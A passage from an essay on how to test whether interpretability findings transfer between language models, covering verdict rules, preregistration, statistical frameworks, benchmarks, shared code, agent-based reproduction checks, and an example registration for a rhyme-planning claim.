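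Finally, researchers should make changes one at a time where possible. When the original model is closed, outsiders cannot change only the model, but they can measure the effects of the other changes on open models, as Van der Ben and colleagues did for the source of the emotion stories. Researchers can also run the new procedure on a model where the answer is already known, as Xu could have done with GPT-2 small. However, changing one thing at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of changes. For example, the prompt that helped Qwen detect injections made Llama 3.3 70B worse at it.

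These checks lead to the following rules:

| Verdict | What the test has to show |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model has the ability, and the effect meets the original criteria, has the predicted sign and clearly exceeds the random baseline |
| Qualified | The effect passes the same checks, but only in part or only under particular conditions, which the researcher has identified by varying them |
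| Contradicted | The claim covers the model, the model has the ability, the positive control works, and the data rule out the smallest effect that would support the claim |
| Undiagnostic | A check that the result depends on has failed, or nobody has run it |

No experiment on the second model can establish that the claim covers it, so the original authors need to say which models they mean.

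## Fixing the test before the second model is opened

The original researchers need to name the models their claim covers before seeing which ones fit it. Otherwise, no result can count against the claim. A second team has the same freedom to fit the test to the results if it picks its layer, prompts or threshold after looking at the data. Pre-registration removes much of that freedom, because researchers publish their predictions, measures and decision rules before they collect the data. Medical researchers have long had to register clinical trials, and psychologists took up the practice after many of their findings failed to replicate.

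### Too many ways to run one experiment

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that people who run behavioural experiments on language models should preregister them too. Another run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can easily try many versions and report only one. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number mentioned earlier. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or a shift away from the number.

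Interpretability experiments offer at least as many choices. With 32 layers, two dictionaries, three token positions and eight steering strengths, a researcher can run 1,536 different experiments. If each had a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, we would expect about 77 to show one.

Vaccaro's template has fields for the exact model checkpoint and numerical precision, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for handling malformed replies. If a language model grades the answers, researchers also enter its version and instructions. The two studies of Llama 3.1 405B used different graders and treated incoherent replies differently, so these fields would have made them easier to compare. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot tests, and on which models. If they tried fifteen, the registered prompt may be the one that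 happened to give the expected answer, though trying that many is not misconduct. For interpretability, the template would need extra fields for the layer, token position, dictionary and steering strength, or for the rule that selects them.

Lin and Liu similarly want the original team to state whether its claim is causal, list the assumptions the claim needs, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers in their audit included such a falsification test, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. A second team could base its registration on a list like this, but at present it has to work out the assumptions itself.

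### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, turns these ideas into a procedure with three stages:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register the exact rule for making it, and only then generate the test data. Test the rule blind on models that played no part in developing it.
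2. **Intervene.** Change the mechanism directly, by editing weights or clamping activations. Vary the strength of the change, and control for other explanations of its effect.
3. **Validate.** Test the claim outside the conditions in which it arose, with all settings frozen.

Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, which are small recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol *x*, the network updates its internal state *h*:

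*h*ₜ₊₁ = tanh(*W* *h*ₜ + *u*ₓ)

where *W* is a matrix of learned weights and *u*ₓ is a learned vector for that symbol. The proposed mechanism consists of dimensions of *h* that behave the same way whichever symbol comes next.

| Stage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Blind prediction on 300 fresh networks | 97.8% precision, 92.0% recall |
| Predict | 15 candidate hypotheses against registered thresholds | 13 rejected |
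| Intervene | Weight edits to the mechanism, with confounds controlled | The predicted break in 393 of 393 cases |
| Validate | Transfer to 12.5 times the original scale, with settings frozen | Success in 160 of 160 cases |

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the rule finds. If, say, 100 of the 300 networks had the predicted property, the rule would have found 92 of them and wrongly flagged about two others. Bugaud had registered the cut-off between a positive and a negative prediction, so he could not choose the one that gave the best results on these 300 networks.

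The 13 rejections may be the most useful figure here. If 15 false hypotheses each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 54% of the time. Readers could not allow for this if a paper reported only the two hypotheses that passed.

Bugaud reports *p*-values below 10⁻⁴² for the interventions and 10⁻⁷¹ for the transfer. These rule out chance, which was hardly the main worry. The range of success rates compatible with the data is more informative. With 160 successes in 160 independent trials, the true rate could be as low as 98%. The controls have to show that the edits broke this mechanism rather than simply damaging the network.

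### From 300 small networks to a few language models

Anyone can train 300 Elman networks, but nobody is going to train 300 large language models to test a claim about rhyme. If all *n* models in a test show an effect, the smallest share of the whole class that could plausibly have it, at 95% confidence, is

0.05^(1/*n*)

| Models tested, all successful | Smallest plausible share of the class |
|---|---|
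| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 23 | 88% |
| 300 | 99% |

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models for rhyme planning, a large number for this field. Even so, the 88% is too high, because the formula assumes independent draws from the class and these models came from only three families. A registered test on language models will therefore usually support a claim about only the models tested, or perhaps about one family.

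Blind prediction is also harder with a model that anyone can download, because no registry can prove that the researcher had not already run the experiment. Bugaud's rule required him to register before generating the test data. Researchers studying a second model could register their prediction before a developer releases the next model in a family. They could also train new seeds of a small model such as Pythia-14M, though that tests only claims about small models.

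The interventions carry over most easily, since researchers can already steer at several strengths and compare the result with random directions. Settings are harder to fix in advance. Opus 4.1 and Llama 405B detected injected concepts best at very different relative depths, so fixing the layer would have made the replication fail just because the best layer was at a different depth. Researchers should fix the rule for picking the layer, for example "the layer that works best on these 50 practice prompts", and test on different prompts.

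The claim also needs to specify which models it covers, even for tiny networks. Bugaud's *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?* studies a certificate that is computed from an Elman network's weights and guarantees correct answers on sequences of any length. The certificate can cover tasks such as "has *ab* appeared yet?", where the answer stays yes once it becomes yes, but Bugaud proves that it cannot cover tasks such as "is the number of *a*'s so far even?", where the answer keeps changing.

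*Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* tests a similar certificate in other architectures. The certified networks stayed fully accurate on sequences of a million symbols, 66,667 times as long as those in training. But the certificate covered only one of 20 GRUs and none of 20 LSTMs (both are recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember). A training recipe based on the same theory still partly worked in gated networks, so the missing certificates are undiagnostic about whether those networks can handle long sequences.

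### Two registered predictions that failed

A researcher who posted on LessWrong in 2026 tried registering predictions for small transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters. The hypothesis was that the residual stream contains a piece of information if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token. The researcher trained models on seven kinds of data and, for two of those kinds, put numerical predictions in a public code repository before training.

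In the first registered test, the models learned paths through mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, but not on where the path began. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe would be unable to identify the starting cell late in the path, meaning that its accuracy would be at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. The probe's accuracy was 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, so the prediction failed.

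The researcher then proposed that attention copies early tokens forward whether or not the model needs them, and tested this on web-server logs. If so, the size of a visitor's first request should still be readable later in the session. It was, with a gap of 0.17 over the untrained model. The running count of large responses should not have been readable, because the model would have to compute it and did not seem to need it. But it was readable, with a gap of 0.29, which fell only to 0.22 when the researcher controlled for position in the session.

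The post counts two successes for the copying idea, but only the server-log result tests it, since the idea came from the maze result. Without the dated predictions, a reader would have had trouble telling the two apart. The researcher also disclosed that the control for position came after the data. The study is too small to settle much about language models, and the researcher had not checked step by step that the models had learned the two registered tasks. Still, registering the predictions took little more than writing a text file. A proper registry would be safer than a code repository, where users can change the date on a commit.

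### What benchmarks and shared code settle

Researchers can reuse some choices from one study to the next. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that fixes the tasks, the models, the measures and the replacement inputs for activation patching. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Developers of new methods can practise on public data, but their final score comes from a private test set. For indirect object identification, the private set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public test or training data.

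One part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. For a circuit *C* in a model *N*, the basic measure is

faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)]

where *m* is the gap in raw score between the two competing answers, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. If the gap is 4 points in the full model, 3 in the circuit and 0 with everything disabled, faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers, which push the right name down, might reach 5 points and score 1.25. Whether that is good depends on the question. It is a better circuit for getting the answer right but a worse description of the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores, one that rewards performance and one that measures distance from the full model, and calculate both over many circuit sizes.

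Researchers also trained a network to contain a known circuit, which lets them check whether a method finds it. A transfer test could use the same network as a positive control. The other models show why a test should first check whether a model can do the task. GPT-2 small chose the right name 92% of the time but scored no more than 9% on any other task.

However, MIB's ranking of methods doesn't show whether a claim transfers between models. A method could find highly faithful circuits in both Llama and Gemma, and we still wouldn't know whether the circuits work the same way. The ranking can still help a second team choose its tools. In MIB, sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons at isolating the variables in a task, while a supervised search for the right directions did best.

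Fixing the replacement inputs matters because they can change the task being tested. If they replace the wrong name with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats each evaluation as a sample. The researcher draws an input and an intervention, computes a score, and estimates the average over all possible draws. The paper reports that results for GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit depend on which interventions can be drawn, so a registration should define that pool.

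Asiaee's statistics also remain valid if the researcher watches the results come in or concentrates on suspected failures. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, checking for significance after each of five equal batches raises the false-positive rate to about 14%. A team that wants to stop early should therefore register a method that allows it.

Shared code removes another source of accidental differences. In *MURANO*, Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) present software that runs the usual steps of an interpretability study in one pipeline. They test it by reproducing two earlier results. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding a "truth" direction to false statements closed 0.88 of the gap between the model's true and false ratings, compared with 0.85 in the original study. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, they found the same three name-mover heads as the original study. Replacing the signal from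 the S-inhibition heads had the expected effect on two of these heads, but a small effect in the opposite direction on the third.

Nobody had fixed a rule for whether two out of three counts as success, even though the model, the task and the heads were all known in advance. Makou and colleagues report the result for each head, which is sensible, but a verdict would have required a rule, and it is easier to choose one fairly beforehand. They also steered Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary entry for California, inspired by the experiments that preceded Golden Gate Claude, and declined to call this a reproduction because the model, dictionary, concept and intervention all differed.

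### Who checks the work, and when

Several institutions now provide venues for replication work. The 2026 BlackboxNLP challenge had four themes: strengthening a paper's baselines, removing parts of its method to see which mattered, testing its finding on other models or tasks, and changing its measure of success. Submissions closed on 31 July 2026.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of the conference. The track accepts successful, partial and failed replications. The original papers must have appeared in leading machine-learning conferences or journals since 2025. Anthropic published several of the claims discussed in earlier sections on its own website, so it is unclear whether retests of those claims would qualify.

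The track also considers only studies that the journal TMLR has already accepted, so reviewers see the design and the results together, when it is too late to ask for a positive control. Some journals in other fields offer registered reports, for which reviewers judge the design before the results exist. That format would suit transfer tests, since most of the arguments in the six cases were about the design.

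Lan and colleagues propose continuing to review papers after publication, on a platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and corrections too small to fill a paper. Useful practices would gradually become guidelines. The platform would also track which claims depend on which others. If someone found that a dictionary entry had the wrong label, for example, readers could see every later result that relied on it. Lan and colleagues also mention Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research.

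Much of the checking is tedious, and AI agents can do some of it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that reads an interpretability paper along with its code and data, reruns the experiments, and tries the finding on new models or inputs. The system was tested on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by humans. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, often because the code did not run.

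The agents agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time. They caught 67 of the 87 failures the humans found, and reported 51 more. When they could not run the code, or could not see it, agreement fell to about 45%. In one project, the agents obtained a correlation of 0.72 where the report gave 0.66, and traced the difference to the choice of examples, which the report had not explained.

One weakness of the evaluation is that the three human judges were members of the team, and only one judged each project. Another is that the system ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which makes it more likely to catch problems but also to raise false alarms. Such a system is well suited to rerunning code, because the answer is usually clear, but it is suited to deciding whether a failure on a new model counts against the claim only if somebody has written down the rules.

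### An example registration

The following registration is an example with invented thresholds. It covers the broad version of the rhyme-planning claim, which is that language models in general choose a line's rhyme before starting the line. Anthropic claimed only that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes does this.

The registration does not specify a layer, attention head or dictionary entry, because these may differ between models that work in the same way. For similar reasons, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the level of explanation as a hypothesis.

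| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the boundary between two lines of a couplet, the model holds the coming rhyme sound, and it uses what it holds there to end the second line |
| Models covered | Open-weight transformers that pass the ability check. The team lists exact checkpoints and excludes any it has already studied for rhyme |
| Prompts | 400 pairs of new first lines that differ only in the last word, in two layouts: with a line break or a slash between the lines |
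| Minimum ability | Without intervention, at least 60% of second lines rhyme in each layout |
| Relative position | The last token before the second line begins |
| Intervention | Copy the activations at that token, in all layers at once, from one first line of the pair to the other, and let the model write the second line |
| Outcome | The share of second lines that rhyme with the copied line, according to a named pronunciation dictionary. Unfinished or garbled lines count as not rhyming |
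| Positive control | The same copy at the last word of the first line changes at least 50% of rhymes to the other sound |
| Baseline | Copy from a line with a third, unrelated rhyme, and count how often the target rhyme appears anyway |
| Smallest effect of interest | 20 percentage points above the baseline |
| Exploratory | Single layers, dictionary entries, and anything the team thinks of later |

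Each model gets its own verdict, based on the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the baseline:

| Verdict | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The whole interval is above 20 points in both layouts |
| Qualified | The whole interval is above 20 points in one layout and below 20 in the other |
| Contradicted | The whole interval is below 20 points in both layouts |
| Undiagnostic | The ability check or the positive control fails, or either interval includes 20 points |

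The first three verdicts also require the model to pass the ability check and the positive control. With 400 pairs and a baseline near zero, the interval around an estimate of 20 points would extend about 4 points on either side. Only models with a true effect close to the threshold would often end up without a verdict for statistical reasons.

For example, if Ma and Rui had found the same redirection rates with 400 pairs and both layouts, and their models had rhymed well enough, their results would have confirmed the claim for Gemma 3 27B and contradicted it for Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Gemma 2 2B would fail the ability check because it rhymed too rarely in Jacopin's test. Anyone setting thresholds now would already know these results, so a fair test would need other models.

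Passing the test would not establish everything that people mean by planning. The boundary token might just relay the sound of the previous word, without the model having chosen a rhyming word or shaped the line to fit it. Claims that the model does either of these need their own predictions. One could adapt Maar and colleagues' regeneration test to check whether the model shapes the line.

### Objections

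Registration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. They can look at anything they like in one model, then write down what they expect in the next. Hollowell did something close to this when he treated his corrected emotion readings only as a clue. Many researchers worry that registration will stifle exploration. Anthropic's team, for example, found rhyme planning in Haiku without predicting it. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field should start out free-form, and want guidelines to set only minimal requirements that can change as researchers learn more.

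A target without a layer number may be too loose, because a team can search until it finds a layer that works. The team can prevent this by patching all layers together, as in the example, or by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and testing it on another. Numerical targets can be loose in other ways. For example, Hong's criterion for a correlation ignored the sign.

Targets can also be too strict. The 60% ability requirement would exclude Gemma 2 2B, although Jacopin's patching test on it was sensitive enough to be informative. A lower requirement would keep that evidence but also include models that rhyme so rarely that even a complete transfer could not reach 20 points. Teams can find reasonable limits by first trying the procedure on a model where the answer is known, such as Gemma 3 27B. They should report that trial as pilot work.

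Registration cannot make up for a weak experiment either. Jacopin fixed his criterion for redirected rhymes in advance, but because of the dictionary entries he chose, the result provided little evidence about planning. A reviewer who saw such a plan beforehand could have asked for a positive control, which is a reason to review the design as well as record the date.
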